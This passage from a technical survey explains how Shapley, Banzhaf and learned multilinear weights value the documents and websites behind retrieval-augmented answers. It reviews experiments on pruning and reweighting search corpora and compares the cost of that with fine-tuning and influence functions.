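where $s_i$ is the slope of source $i$ at that solution, and they use $s_i$ as the score. One round of updates from weights of one half gives the Banzhaf values, which are 3, 3 and 2 in the example. At $T=2$, further rounds bring A and B down to about 1.76 each and leave C at 2. A and B fall below C because each one's score now reflects how likely the other is to be present. As $T$ approaches zero, the entropy term stops mattering and the weights go to 0 or 1. In Bian and colleagues' tests on training data, removing the highest-scored examples first sometimes hurt accuracy faster with their scores than with Shapley or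 Banzhaf values, and sometimes there was little difference.

### The exact gradient for the additive top-K utility

Each slope is a sum over every coalition of the other documents, so computing it directly is as slow as computing exact Shapley values. Lyu and colleagues avoid this for the additive top-K utility, which depends only on the scores $u_i$ of the answers from single documents.

The calculation treats one validation question at a time and numbers the documents by rank. Adding document $i$ to a random selection of the others can change the utility in two ways:

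1. If the selection has fewer than $K$ documents, document $i$ joins them and pushes nothing out. The utility changes by $u_i/K$.
2. If the selection has at least $K$ documents and fewer than $K$ of them rank above $i$, document $i$ takes the place of the one in $K$th position. If that one has score $e$, the utility changes by $(u_i - e)/K$.

If $K$ or more documents already rank above $i$, adding $i$ does not change the utility. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) divides the coalitions in the same way and shows that this works for any utility that depends only on the top $K$.

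What remains is to find how likely each case is. Lyu and colleagues use two sets of probabilities. The subset probability $P_k(a,b)$ is the chance that the selection includes exactly $k$ of the documents ranked from $a$ to $b$. The boundary-value probability $B_k(i,e)$ is the chance that, counting down from rank $i$, the $k$th document in the selection has score $e$. Both follow from dynamic programming, which builds each answer from the answers to smaller problems. For the second, the calculation starts at the bottom of the ranking and works up:

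$$B_k(i,e) = (1-w_i)\,B_k(i+1,e) + w_i\,B_{k-1}(i+1,e) \qquad (k > 1).$$

The selection either leaves out document $i$, so all $k$ documents come from below it, or includes document $i$, so the other $k-1$ come from below it. For $k=1$, the last term is $w_i$ if document $i$ has score $e$, and zero otherwise.

The contribution from the first case is then

$$\frac{u_i}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \sum_{j=0}^{k} P_j(1,i-1)\,P_{k-j}(i+1,M),$$

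where the double sum is the chance that fewer than $K$ other documents are in the selection. The contribution from the second case is

$$\sum_{e} \frac{u_i - e}{K} \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} P_j(1,i-1)\,B_{K-j}(i+1,e).$$

Here $j$ documents rank above $i$, so $i$ pushes out the $(K-j)$th document below it. Adding the two contributions gives the slope for one question, and averaging these slopes over the validation set gives the slope the optimizer uses.

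In the three-passage example, $K=1$, passage 1 gives a wrong answer, and passages 2 and 3 give right ones. With all weights at 0.5, the chance that neither of the other two passages is selected is 0.25. The calculation for passage 1 also uses the chance that the highest-ranked selected passage below it gives a right answer. Working up from passage 3 gives $B_1(3,1) = 0.5$ and then $B_1(2,1) = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75$.

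| Passage | Joins an empty selection | Pushes out a lower passage | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wrong) | $0.25 \times 0 = 0$ | $0.75 \times (0-1) = -0.75$ | −0.75 |
| 2 (right) | $0.25 \times 1 = 0.25$ | $0.25 \times (1-1) = 0$ | 0.25 |
| 3 (right) | $0.25 \times 1 = 0.25$ | never happens | 0.25 |

These slopes are the passages' Banzhaf values because all the weights are one half. With a step size of 0.2, the first step lowers passage 1's weight from 0.5 to 0.35 and raises the other two weights to 0.55. The expected utility rises from 0.375 to about 0.52. Passage 1's weight reaches zero on the fourth step. The weights of passages 2 and 3 continue toward 1, but more and more slowly, because each passage makes the other less necessary.

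For $N$ validation questions, $M$ documents and $V$ possible scores, the time for one gradient grows as

$$N\,(M \log M + MK^2 + MKV).$$

The first term counts the steps for sorting the documents by rank, and the other two count the steps for the two cases. For a question with 50 documents, $K=10$ and answers that are either right or wrong, the total is about 6,000 steps, up to a constant factor. Each further round of gradient ascent repeats the arithmetic without running the language model again.

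One can simplify the calculation further, because the utility depends on the displaced document only through its average score. Let $E_m(i+1)$ be the expected score of the $m$th document in the selection below rank $i$, counting zero if there are fewer than $m$. The slope for one question is then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=0}^{K-1} P_j(1,i-1)\,\big[u_i - E_{K-j}(i+1)\big].$$

After sorting, this takes time proportional to $MK$ and no longer depends on $V$, which helps if a judge gives many different grades. The formula also shows that a document gains weight if its answer scores higher than the answer from the document it would replace, so a page that is right 40% of the time can gain weight if the pages it would replace are right only 30% of the time.

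An empty place counts as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so this utility penalizes a wrong document only when a better one could take its place. With $K=3$ in the three-passage example, passage 1 would never displace another passage, so its slope would be zero and its weight would stay at 0.5.

### A cut-off rank for large corpora

Computing the exact gradient still takes longer as the corpus grows. However, a document far down the ranking almost never reaches the top $K$, because the selection would have to leave out nearly everything above it. Lyu and colleagues choose a small tolerance $\epsilon$ and find the first rank at which the chance of reaching the top $K$ is below $\epsilon$. They set the slopes to zero from that rank onward and leave those documents out when computing the other slopes. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the error in each slope is at most $\epsilon$.

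To find the cut-off quickly, they use a bound on the probability instead of computing it. Let $\mu$ be the sum of the weights of all documents that rank above $i$, which is the number of them one expects in the selection. When $\mu$ is greater than $K-1$, the chance that document $i$ reaches the top $K$ is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu-K+1)^2}{2\mu}\right).$$

For $K=10$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, $\mu$ has to reach about 23.8. With all weights at 0.5, that requires 48 higher-ranked documents, however large the corpus is. The bound is conservative, since the exact probability is already below 0.01 once 33 documents rank higher. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, each question came with only 50 pages, so the cut-off would remove almost nothing at the starting weights. The cut-off matters much more when the retriever ranks a whole corpus.

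Nearest-neighbor Shapley needed the first hundred documents to meet the same tolerance. The Shapley value gives substantial weight to very small coalitions, in which even a low-ranked document can reach the top $K$. In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) show the difference by adding randomly labeled training points far from their test cases. The added points all had Banzhaf values of zero, and the Banzhaf values of the original points did not change. The Shapley values of the original points fell by more than 25% in total, because some of the credit went to the added points.

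Lyu and colleagues prove that the cut-off depends only on $K$, and not on the size of the corpus, if every weight is above some constant $\lambda$. The cut-off rank is then at most about

$$\frac{4}{\lambda}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \frac{2(K-1)}{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, this guarantees a cut-off by about rank 73. But the optimizer is meant to push the weights of bad documents toward 0, so the condition can fail as the weights improve. In practice, the cut-off depends on the sum of the weights near the top of the ranking. If seven in ten documents have a weight of 0 and the rest have a weight of 1, spread evenly through the ranking, the cut-off comes after about 80 documents. If the top thousand documents for a question all have a weight of 0, the calculation has to go beyond them.

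### Sampling for other utilities

The two-case calculation doesn't work when the model reads several documents together, because the answer no longer has a separate score for each document. For such utilities, Lyu and colleagues estimate the slopes by sampling. They apply the cut-off, draw a random selection of the other documents according to the current weights, evaluate the utility with and without document $i$, and average the differences. The number of samples for each document and question is

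$$\left\lceil \frac{2}{\epsilon^2} \ln \frac{2N}{\delta} \right\rceil,$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. With 250 questions, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this is 1,843 samples. If 48 documents remain after the cut-off, one gradient takes about 44 million evaluations of the utility, and each new set of weights needs another gradient. The additive utility would need about 12,000 answers in total for the same documents.

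One could reduce the number of evaluations a lot by using each sample to estimate every document's slope. Since the system includes documents independently, a document's slope is the average utility of the selections that contain it minus the average utility of those that don't. ContextCite uses its random prompts in a similar way. Each evaluation still requires running the language model again on a different set of documents.

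Exact formulas also avoid sampling error. Lyu and Peng compared exact Shapley values with estimates computed in the same time from random arrival orders, for nearest-neighbor regression with ten validation points. Kendall's tau between the two rankings fell from 0.93 with 150 training points to 0.34 with 100,000. They did not test learned weights, but sampled slopes for a large corpus may be similarly unreliable for the many documents whose effects are close to zero.

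### One weight for all pages of a website

Lyu and colleagues require all pages from one website to have the same weight, so that the weights also cover pages that the retriever never fetches for a validation question. In each round, they update each page's weight separately, average the new weights for each website, and give that average to all its pages. This adds little computation, since averaging takes time proportional to the number of pages.

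They also give an exact method that treats each website as a single source, either entirely present or entirely absent. Adding a website can push several documents out of the top $K$ at once, so the method must track which document is in $K$th place before and after the addition. With $T$ pages from $M$ websites, its running time grows as $N T^2 M^2$ if $K$ and the number of possible scores stay fixed. They say this takes a lot of computation, and they use the averaging method in their experiments.

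The two methods solve different optimization problems. With averaging, the pages of a website share a probability, but the system still includes each page independently. Suppose the top two pages for a question come from one website, the first gives a wrong answer, the second gives a right one, and $K=1$. The system answers correctly only when it leaves out the first page and includes the second. With a shared weight $w$, the expected utility is $w(1-w)$, which is highest at $w = 0.5$. Keeping or dropping the whole website gives a utility of zero.

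The result about corners no longer applies, because the function is not linear in the shared weight. An intermediate weight can mean that a website has both good and bad pages that compete for the same questions, and that leaving some out at random helps. It can also mean that the optimizer stopped early or had no evidence, and the weight alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

It is also hard to tell from a website's weight how much evidence supports it. Lyu and colleagues ran 50 rounds with a step size of 500. For $K=10$ and 250 validation questions, a search result that belongs to one question has a slope of at most $1/2500$, so one round moves its weight by at most 0.2. Averaging over a website's results leaves that maximum unchanged. A website with a single result can therefore reach 0 or 1 as fast as one with a hundred results that all push in the same direction. Fifty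 rounds are enough for both, so one lucky answer could be enough to keep a website.

### Separate answers and missing signals

Because the additive utility scores each document separately, neither of the two documents about the weather in Savrak can gain weight. An irrelevant page can wrongly gain weight if the model learned the answer in training and gives it despite the page, because the page then scores 1.

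The additive utility also differs from the majority vote in Lyu and colleagues' system, and maximizing one does not always maximize the other. Suppose that with website X in the corpus, nine of the ten top pages give the right answer to one question and four give the right answer to another. Without X, six are right on each. Keeping X raises the average share of right pages from 0.6 to 0.65. But if the wrong pages agree with each other, keeping X reduces the number of questions the vote gets right from two to one.

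Zhang and colleagues use a hard-label utility, which is 1 if the nearest neighbors' vote gives the right label and 0 otherwise, instead of the averaged version, which they call soft-label. They say the soft version gives more finely graded contributions, while the hard version identifies the most decisive points. They prove that computing Banzhaf values for weighted votes is #P-hard, so a fast exact method for every case is very unlikely. For votes of equal weight and two possible labels, however, their algorithm takes time proportional to $nk^2$, with $n$ training points and $k$ neighbors. Since Banzhaf values are slopes at weights of one half, a similar calculation could probably supply gradients for the vote at other weights. Questions with many possible wrong answers would be harder, because the right answer can win with fewer than half of the votes.

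A system can also keep unreliable sources but give them less weight. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes RA-RAG, a system that estimates how reliable each source is and weights its vote accordingly. On Natural Questions with one adversarial source, ordinary majority voting was right on 74.4% of questions and RA-RAG on 73.8%. With seven adversarial sources, the figures were 31.2% and 55.2%. RA-RAG's reliability weight determines how much a source's answer counts once the system has retrieved it, whereas a multilinear weight is the probability of having the source in the corpus.

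If the retriever fetches none of a website's pages for any validation question, every slope for that website is zero and its weight stays at the starting value of 0.5. Reweighting would then include its pages half the time. Pruning would keep all its pages at a threshold of 0.4 and delete them all at 0.6, although the validation set contains no evidence about their value.

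## Experiments on pruning and reweighting a search corpus

In 2023, Lyu and colleagues tested their learned weights on results from a commercial search engine. The language models they used are several generations old, so the accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest. But the comparison between methods still matters, because few researchers have run similar experiments since.

### How the test worked

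The Wikipedia questions came from WikiFact, and Lyu and colleagues treated each of 70 relations as a separate task. A website could therefore receive a high weight for questions about authors and a low one for questions about currencies.

The experiments used the same set-up as the leave-one-out scores, with 50 Bing results per question and a majority vote among the ten highest-ranked. The model was GPT-JT, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and each result included Bing's short text snippet.

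They repeated the whole procedure for 64 random splits of each task's questions into validation and test halves. This averages out random variation between splits, but it doesn't add new questions.

Lyu and colleagues used the weights to prune and to reweight the search corpus. Pruning deletes every result whose website has a weight below a cut-off, which they tuned on the validation half. They tuned the cut-off for the leave-one-out baseline in the same way. Reweighting keeps each result with a probability equal to its website's weight. They drew 32 random corpora this way and averaged the accuracy.

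### Results on WikiFact

| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-JT without search results | 21.4% |
| GPT-JT with search results | 33.3% |
| The same, pruned by leave-one-out | 35.8% |
| The same, reweighted by learned weights | 38.0% |
| The same, pruned by learned weights | 39.2% |
| GPT-3.5 without search results | 33.9% |

These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text gives 36.9% for reweighting and 37.7% for pruning, and the paper doesn't explain the mismatch. The separate pruning results for the 70 relations average about 39.2%, so the table is probably right. If the text is right, learned pruning beats leave-one-out by 1.9 points rather than 3.4.

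Pruning removed 71.5% of the corpus on average, or about 36 of the 50 results for each question. The removed results were not necessarily all wrong, because pruning may also have deleted sites that no validation question retrieved, depending on the cut-off.

Learned pruning did better than leave-one-out in all 70 relations, though the gain was small. Reweighting usually did better too, but on questions about genre, for example, it scored 23.4% and leave-one-out scored 23.8%.

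Part of the improvement could have come from simply changing $K$, the number of search results used. On questions about film directors, pruning raised accuracy from 32.1% to 47.4%, but using only the top result without pruning gave 48.1%. Here the weights mostly undid the harm from taking a vote among ten results. Lyu and colleagues also report accuracy with one and with 50 results. Choosing the best of these three values of $K$ for each relation would have given an average of about 35%, nearly as much as leave-one-out pruning. Learned pruning did better than that, so it must have captured something about the websites that choosing $K$ does not.

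It is less clear whether the optimization itself was necessary. Lyu and colleagues did not compare their weights with Shapley values, although they could have used the nearest-neighbor formula to calculate these from the same stored answers with little extra computation. They also did not test the obvious simpler method of ranking websites by the share of their results that gave the right answer. Leave-one-out is a weak baseline here because many websites score zero, and no cut-off can separate them.

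### The comparison with GPT-3.5

The paper claims that GPT-JT, a small model, outperformed GPT-3.5 when given a search engine. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, had to answer from memory, but it still beat the pruned system in 28 of the 70 relations. When asked which office a country's head of government holds, GPT-3.5 was right 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for GPT-JT with pruned results. Pruning can't help much if few of the search results lead to the right answer.

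In an appendix, Lyu and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 the search results, for five of the relations:

| Average over five relations | GPT-JT | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No search results | 24.2% | 42.9% |
| Search results | 44.4% | 54.1% |
| Pruned by leave-one-out | 46.0% | 55.2% |
| Pruned by learned weights | 49.1% | 57.5% |

GPT-3.5 without pruning scores 5 points higher than GPT-JT with pruning on the same search results. Learned pruning still helps GPT-3.5, the larger model, but by 3.4 points compared with 4.7 for GPT-JT. Five relations are too few to show whether the benefit keeps shrinking as models improve.

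### Filling in missing table entries

Lyu and colleagues also used search results to fill in the missing cities in a table of restaurants and the missing manufacturers in a table of electronics products.

| System | Restaurants | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-JT without search results | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| GPT-JT with search results | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Pruned by leave-one-out | 75.6% | 80.8% |
| Reweighted by learned weights | 76.0% | 81.5% |
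| Pruned by learned weights | 76.1% | 81.3% |
| GPT-3.5 without search results | 46.3% | 76.4% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from having search results. The learned weights beat leave-one-out by less than one point on either table.

### Planted errors

To test the weights on unreliable sources, Lyu and colleagues made five copies of the search results for each question. They replaced the correct answer with a wrong one in a share of the pages, from 0% in the cleanest copy to 80% in the dirtiest. This gave about 250 pages per question, 40% of them corrupted. They divided each copy into ten sources by search rank, for 50 sources in total.

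Accuracy fell from 33.3% to 27.0%. Pruning by leave-one-out raised it to 31.1%, reweighting to 33.0% and learned pruning to 33.5%. However, the errors were easy to filter out. One copy was entirely clean, so deleting the other four would have restored the original search results and their 33.3% accuracy. The boundaries between sources also matched the noise levels exactly, whereas one site on the real web can have both careful and careless pages. Each of the 50 sources supplied about five pages for every question, which is plenty of evidence, while many real sites appear only once or twice in a validation set.

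The recovery was also uneven. On questions about discoverers and inventors, accuracy fell from 34.3% to 12.3%, and learned pruning raised it only to 27.5%. On questions about directors, accuracy after pruning was 42.3%, well above the 32.1% for the clean corpus. This is probably because the sources were divided by rank, so the weights could favor the top search results as well as the clean copies.

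### Fabricated Wikipedia pages

In another test, an OpenAI model wrote five imitation Wikipedia pages for each question. Lyu and colleagues placed them above all the real search results, where they controlled half of the ten votes. Average accuracy went up, from 33.3% to 38.2%. The model that wrote the pages often knew the answer, so the pages passed its knowledge on to GPT-JT. Where it usually didn't know, they did harm:

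| Relation | GPT-3.5 from memory | Real results | Real results, pruned | Fabricated pages added | Fabricated pages added, then pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 17.1% | 48.2% | 53.6% | 36.0% | 53.7% |
| Place of death | 20.2% | 38.3% | 45.6% | 33.5% | 45.5% |
| Official language | 69.1% | 42.6% | 55.8% | 70.1% | 72.7% |
| All 70 relations | 33.9% | 33.3% | 39.2% | 38.2% | 41.8% |

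This is better evidence for the method than the planted errors. Learned pruning restored accuracy on places of birth and death to its level without the fabricated pages, and kept the benefit of those pages for official languages. Leave-one-out pruning averaged 39.9% and reweighting 41.0%. The weights measure only whether a source helps on the validation questions, so an invented page with the right answer can get as high a weight as a real one.

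### Later experiments

Researchers have pruned retrieval corpora by other criteria and pruned passages for single questions, but little or no published work prunes a whole search corpus by Shapley values or multilinear weights with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest experiments each test only part of this approach.

**Removing whole sources.** *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to scoring sources in a large corpus. (The lead author is a different Lyu.) The team built a collection of 380 billion words from sources such as web pages, textbooks, mathematics sites and code, and tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on exam-style questions. With retrieval from ArXiv papers alone, the model averaged 48.0%, slightly worse than the 48.3% it averaged with no retrieval. It averaged 48.4% with GitHub code alone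 and 49.0% with Reddit posts alone.

Results got worse when the researchers removed these three sources, which an operator might reasonably have dropped, along with a collection of books. The loss on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, was 1.8%. That is at most about eight questions, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but the result is still a reason not to delete a group of sources just because each one looks unimportant.

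Lyu, Duan and colleagues had already cut their web text from 894 billion words to 172 billion with quality filters developed for training data. The filters rate a page from its text, so they also work on pages that no validation question would retrieve. The finished collection gave better results on a broad multiple-choice exam than an earlier web-scale collection that needed about 25 times as much memory. However, the researchers had also added new sources, so filtering may not explain all of the difference.

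**Removing facts the model has learned.** In *Zero-RAG*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) pruned Wikipedia of facts that their main model had already learned. They had a language model write questions about a sample of sentences, checked whether the main model could answer them without retrieval, and trained a smaller model to predict the result for the remaining sentences. The table shows accuracy with Llama 3.3 70B.

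| Wikipedia removed | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | EntityQuestions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 35.8% |
| 30% | 82.4% | 48.5% | 60.4% | 34.8% |
| 70% | 82.1% | 46.2% | 56.3% | 32.9% |

Removing 30% made retrieval 22% faster. Accuracy fell by about 3 points on HotpotQA and EntityQuestions, so Luo and colleagues' claim that performance stayed intact is fair for TriviaQA but not for those two datasets. Unlike in the 2023 experiments, pruning never raised accuracy, probably because Wikipedia is fairly clean and had less harmful text to remove.

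They also report that adding a passage with the relevant fact lowered accuracy by about 20 points on questions the model could already answer. They had selected questions that the model got right, so accuracy could only stay the same or fall.

In *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2025) used leave-one-out error to choose passages for each question. They retrieved ten Wikipedia passages per question, removed duplicates, and kept only passages whose removal would make the correct answer less likely. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 37.0% to 45.8%.

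Computing these scores requires the correct answer, which a working system doesn't have. The researchers therefore trained a small model to predict the scores, which raised accuracy to 42.5%. With Qwen2.5 7B, the predictor raised accuracy from 38.5% to 47.4%. The gains were much smaller on some other tasks and close to zero for long answers.

About 80% of the passages had scores near zero, so most of the benefit depends on a small minority. Deng and colleagues' method can discard a passage for one question and keep it for the next, which a fixed weight for each website doesn't allow. But the scores don't show which websites to keep in the corpus.

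Chen and colleagues similarly use estimated Shapley values to prune sentences from a prompt, in what they call feasibility studies. Pruning a whole corpus this way could be riskier. Copies of a fact split its Shapley value, so each copy can score low, and an operator who deleted the lowest-scored documents might delete every copy of a widely reported fact. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) also shows this splitting of value in clusters of training data.

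**Pruning by past success.** Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, tried a score that requires no extra model runs. Their system used language models to operate X-ray microscopes, with instructions retrieved from a database. They logged 49,109 retrievals over 1,949 test runs and, for each document, compared the pass rate of runs that retrieved it with the pass rate of runs that didn't.

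Some low-scored documents were out of date, such as instructions for handing work to other agents in a system that had only one. But deleting low-scored documents did not consistently improve performance. A document that the system retrieves mainly for hard tasks will look harmful even if it helps. In a final comparison using Claude Sonnet 4, a heavily pruned database gave the best overall result, though the model did about as well on the standard tests with no database.

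*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* introduces RA-RAG, which weights sources by reliability without needing known answers. It generates an answer to each question from every source, takes a weighted vote, raises the weight of sources whose answers agreed with the result, and repeats. With 1,000 simulated sources and GPT-4o-mini, using the four most reliable sources gave 68.9% accuracy on Natural Questions. Using the four most reliable sources with relevant information gave 76.8%, close to the 78.0% from using all 1,000. Overall reliability alone is therefore a poor guide to which sources to use for a particular question.

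RA-RAG's test on real sources covered only two politicians and one social media account. Its reliability estimates for them were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 from fact-checkers' verdicts. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sets the weights by hand for each type of source instead of learning them, in a collection of 120 health documents. The share of the top five results that were relevant rose from 48% to 72%, but this measures retrieval, not the quality of the answers.

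## Cost compared with fine-tuning

Pruning improves answers without changing the language model's parameters. Lyu and colleagues conclude that learning the weights takes less computation than fine-tuning, which usually has to pass errors back through the whole model. They timed the learning of the weights but not a fine-tuning run, and their timings exclude producing an answer from every retrieved page.

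### Learning weights from stored answers

The researchers ran their program on a four-core laptop processor. For three WikiFact relations, with 1,700 to 2,700 questions each and 50 search results per question, one gradient update took 2 to 4 milliseconds. At that rate, the 50 rounds in their pruning experiments would take at most 0.2 seconds.

Timing tests also covered artificial data with up to 100 million entries, where an entry is one search result for one question. A pass over the largest set took 6.3 seconds, so 50 passes would take just over five minutes. The time grew in proportion to the number of entries.

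Even the smallest of the three relations has about 85,000 search results. A model with 6 billion parameters can't generate that many answers in a few milliseconds, so these runs must have started from stored answers.

### Adding the cost of the answers

A rough estimate with invented round numbers shows how much this matters. Take 1,000 validation questions with 50 pages each, a prompt of 300 tokens for each page, and a model with 6 billion parameters. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because passing the errors back is roughly twice as much work as running the model forward. Producing the answers therefore takes about

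$$1{,}000 \times 50 \times 300 \times (6 \times 10^9) \times 2 = 1.8 \times 10^{17}$$

operations, ignoring the few tokens in each short answer. The last column below assumes a graphics processor (GPU) that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second.

| Task | Tokens processed | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce an answer from every page | 15 million | $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ | 30 minutes |
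| Learn the weights from stored answers, 50 rounds | none | about $3 \times 10^{8}$ | under a second on a laptop |
| Fine-tune for three passes on 1,000 question-answer pairs of 50 tokens | 150,000 | $5.4 \times 10^{15}$ | 1 minute |
| Fine-tune for one pass on the retrieved prompts | 15 million | $5.4 \times 10^{17}$ | 90 minutes |

Learning the weights takes almost no computation if the answers are already stored, and Lyu and colleagues' claim is then clearly right. If the model still has to generate the answers, valuation takes about 33 times as much computation as fine-tuning on the short pairs, but a third as much as fine-tuning on the retrieved prompts.

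The model's size doesn't affect this comparison. Training on one token takes as much computation as reading three, so valuation takes less computation than fine-tuning only if the fine-tuning would process more than 5 million tokens, counting repeats. With three passes over pairs totaling 50 tokens each, that is about 33,000 pairs.

Two techniques could change this comparison. If every prompt starts with the same instructions and examples, the model can process that part once and reuse the result. Fine-tuning can use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, lowering the 6 operations per parameter to about 4.

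Few systems will already have the single-page answers stored. In normal use, Lyu and colleagues' system answers from only ten of the 50 pages for a question. Valuation adds the work of generating answers from the other 40, because pruning can move lower-ranked pages into the top ten. A system that puts all its documents into one prompt has no single-page answers.

The same stored answers can be used to compute leave-one-out errors for websites, nearest-neighbor Shapley values and multilinear weights. When the search engine finds new pages, the model only has to answer from those, and relearning the weights is quick. Switching to a different language model requires generating all the answers again.

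### Model calls per question

The table compares the methods for retrieved documents, using an example of ten documents of 300 tokens each. The last column counts the source text that the model processes, because a call with one document in the prompt takes much less computation than a call with ten.

| Method | Calls for $n$ sources | Calls for ten | Tokens of source text read |
|---|---|---|---|
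| Leave-one-out | $n+1$ | 11 | 30,000 |
| AttriBoT | about $n+1$, many shortened or on a smaller model | about 11 | up to about 30,000 |
| Exact Shapley, Banzhaf and other semivalues | $2^n$ | 1,024 | 1.5 million |
| Sampled arrival orders | about $n$ per order | 500 for 50 orders | 825,000 |
| KernelSHAP | chosen by the user | 32 to 100 | 48,000 to 150,000 |
| ContextCite | chosen by the user | 32 to 256 | 48,000 to 384,000 |
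| RAG-E | $10n$, or $2^n$ if that is fewer | 100 | 150,000 |
| Cluster Shapley with $m$ groups | $2^m-1$ | 63 for six groups | 96,000 |
| MaxShapley | $n$ ratings per key point | 50 ratings for five points | 3,000 to 15,000, depending on how ratings are combined |
| Nearest-neighbor Shapley, or multilinear weights with the additive utility | $n$ | 10 | 3,000 |
| Multilinear weights with any other utility | at most $2^n$ if results are stored | up to 1,024 | up to 1.5 million |

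Two methods don't fit the table. TracLLM needs up to about 1,160 calls for 200 passages, and the number of calls Liaw and colleagues' method needs depends on the accuracy required.

Calls also cost more when the utility measures correctness, because each one requires a new answer and often grades for that answer. Cluster Shapley's 63 combinations would require 63 summaries and, at four grades per summary, 252 grading calls.

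How often the calculation must be repeated matters more than the number of calls it takes each time. The system can compute multilinear weights from one round of answers on a validation set and reuse them for every later question. ContextCite explains one answer at a time, so each new answer needs at least another 32 calls. Explaining 1,000 answers this way with the 6-billion-parameter model takes about $5.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations, slightly more than the larger fine-tuning run above. But an auditor can't use fine-tuning to trace an answer to its sources, so the comparison with fine-tuning makes sense only when the goal is a more accurate system.

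Even then, pruning and fine-tuning fix different faults. Pruning can remove the page that wrongly lists Tolkien as the author of *Old Rambling House*. Fine-tuning might correct the model's answer about that story, but the page would stay in the corpus and could lead another model to the wrong answer. Fine-tuning on a thousand question-answer pairs about authors would also do little to improve the model's answers about books outside that set.

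Pruning can't supply a missing fact or teach the model to read a table, combine two documents or answer in the required format. Fine-tuning can help with those skills. An operator should therefore find out why the answers are wrong before comparing prices.

### Sources used in training

Sources used in training cost far more to value, because every coalition needs its own training run.

Anthropic published a set of 160,800 preference pairs, each with two replies to the same conversation and a record of which one a person preferred. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) estimate in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* that fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter model on these pairs 100 times would take at least 2,600 hours (26 per run) on one A100, a data-center GPU.

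If the pairs came from ten suppliers, leave-one-out would need 11 runs and 286 GPU-hours. Exact Shapley values would need 1,024 runs and about 26,600 GPU-hours, or three years on a single GPU. Applying leave-one-out to each pair instead of each supplier would take more than 470 years on the same GPU.

Training a much smaller model on each coalition saves computation, but it assumes that the small model ranks the sources as the large one would. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) use logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and multiply the resulting scores by a factor that depends on the sizes of the two models. The factor is the same for every source, so it can't correct a wrong ranking. They say the ranking assumption needs testing for each target model.

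### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of a training document from the finished model. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model predicts a text, and its gradient $\nabla\ell$ lists how the loss changes with each parameter. For a training document $x_i$ and an answer $x_q$, the influence is

$$I(x_i \to x_q) = \nabla\ell(x_q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(x_i).$$

The calculation has three steps:

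1. Compute the gradient for the training document. This shows which way the document pushes the parameters.
2. Multiply it by $H^{-1}$. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, so this step estimates how far the parameters would really move, given that the other training data hold them in place.
3. Take the dot product with the gradient for the answer. A positive result means that training on the document makes the answer more probable.

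A model with one parameter, which always predicts the same number, shows how the influence estimate works. Training on 1, 2 and 6 with squared error sets that number to their average, 3. Retraining without the 6 would give 1.5. The estimate divides the gradient for the 6, $3-6=-3$, by the number of examples and by a curvature of 1. It therefore predicts a shift of −1, to 2 instead of 1.5. With 1,000 examples, the estimated shift would be only 0.1% too small. Language models have a much more complicated loss, so the estimate can be wrong even with a lot of data.

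Influence functions approximate leave-one-out error, so they also undervalue sources that have copies. They can also fail on small datasets. In a very small test by Xu and colleagues, influence scores in several subject areas were negatively correlated with the sources' measured usefulness to the same classifier.

For a language model, $H$ is far too large to compute. With 7 billion parameters, it would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Many methods leave it out and use only the dot product of the two gradients. Storing the gradients is still a problem. Ran, Xie and colleagues calculate that the gradients for 10,000 training examples would take up about 140 terabytes (*Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, 2026).

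### Readout sketching

Ran and colleagues avoid most of this storage with RISE, a method that uses only the gradient of the model's output layer. This layer turns the model's last internal state, a list of numbers $h$, into a probability for every possible next token. Ran and colleagues found that the output layer has a much larger gradient than a typical internal layer, and that the difference grows with model size.

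The gradient of this layer is also simple to compute. At each position in the text, it is the product of $h$ and the prediction error $r$, which is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted for the correct token. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second is correct, then $r = (0.7, -0.8, 0.1)$. The dot product of two such gradients is the similarity of the errors times the similarity of the states:

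$$(r_q \cdot r_i)\,(h_q \cdot h_i).$$

Both lists are computed by running the model forward, without backpropagation. RISE then compresses the lists with a random projection, called a sketch, that roughly preserves dot products. It also computes a second score that compares errors by meaning, so a paraphrase can match the original.

For OLMo-3, a model with 32 billion parameters, processing 5,000 training examples took about five minutes and 73 gigabytes of GPU memory. Each later query took less than a tenth of a second. Two methods based on full gradients ran out of memory.

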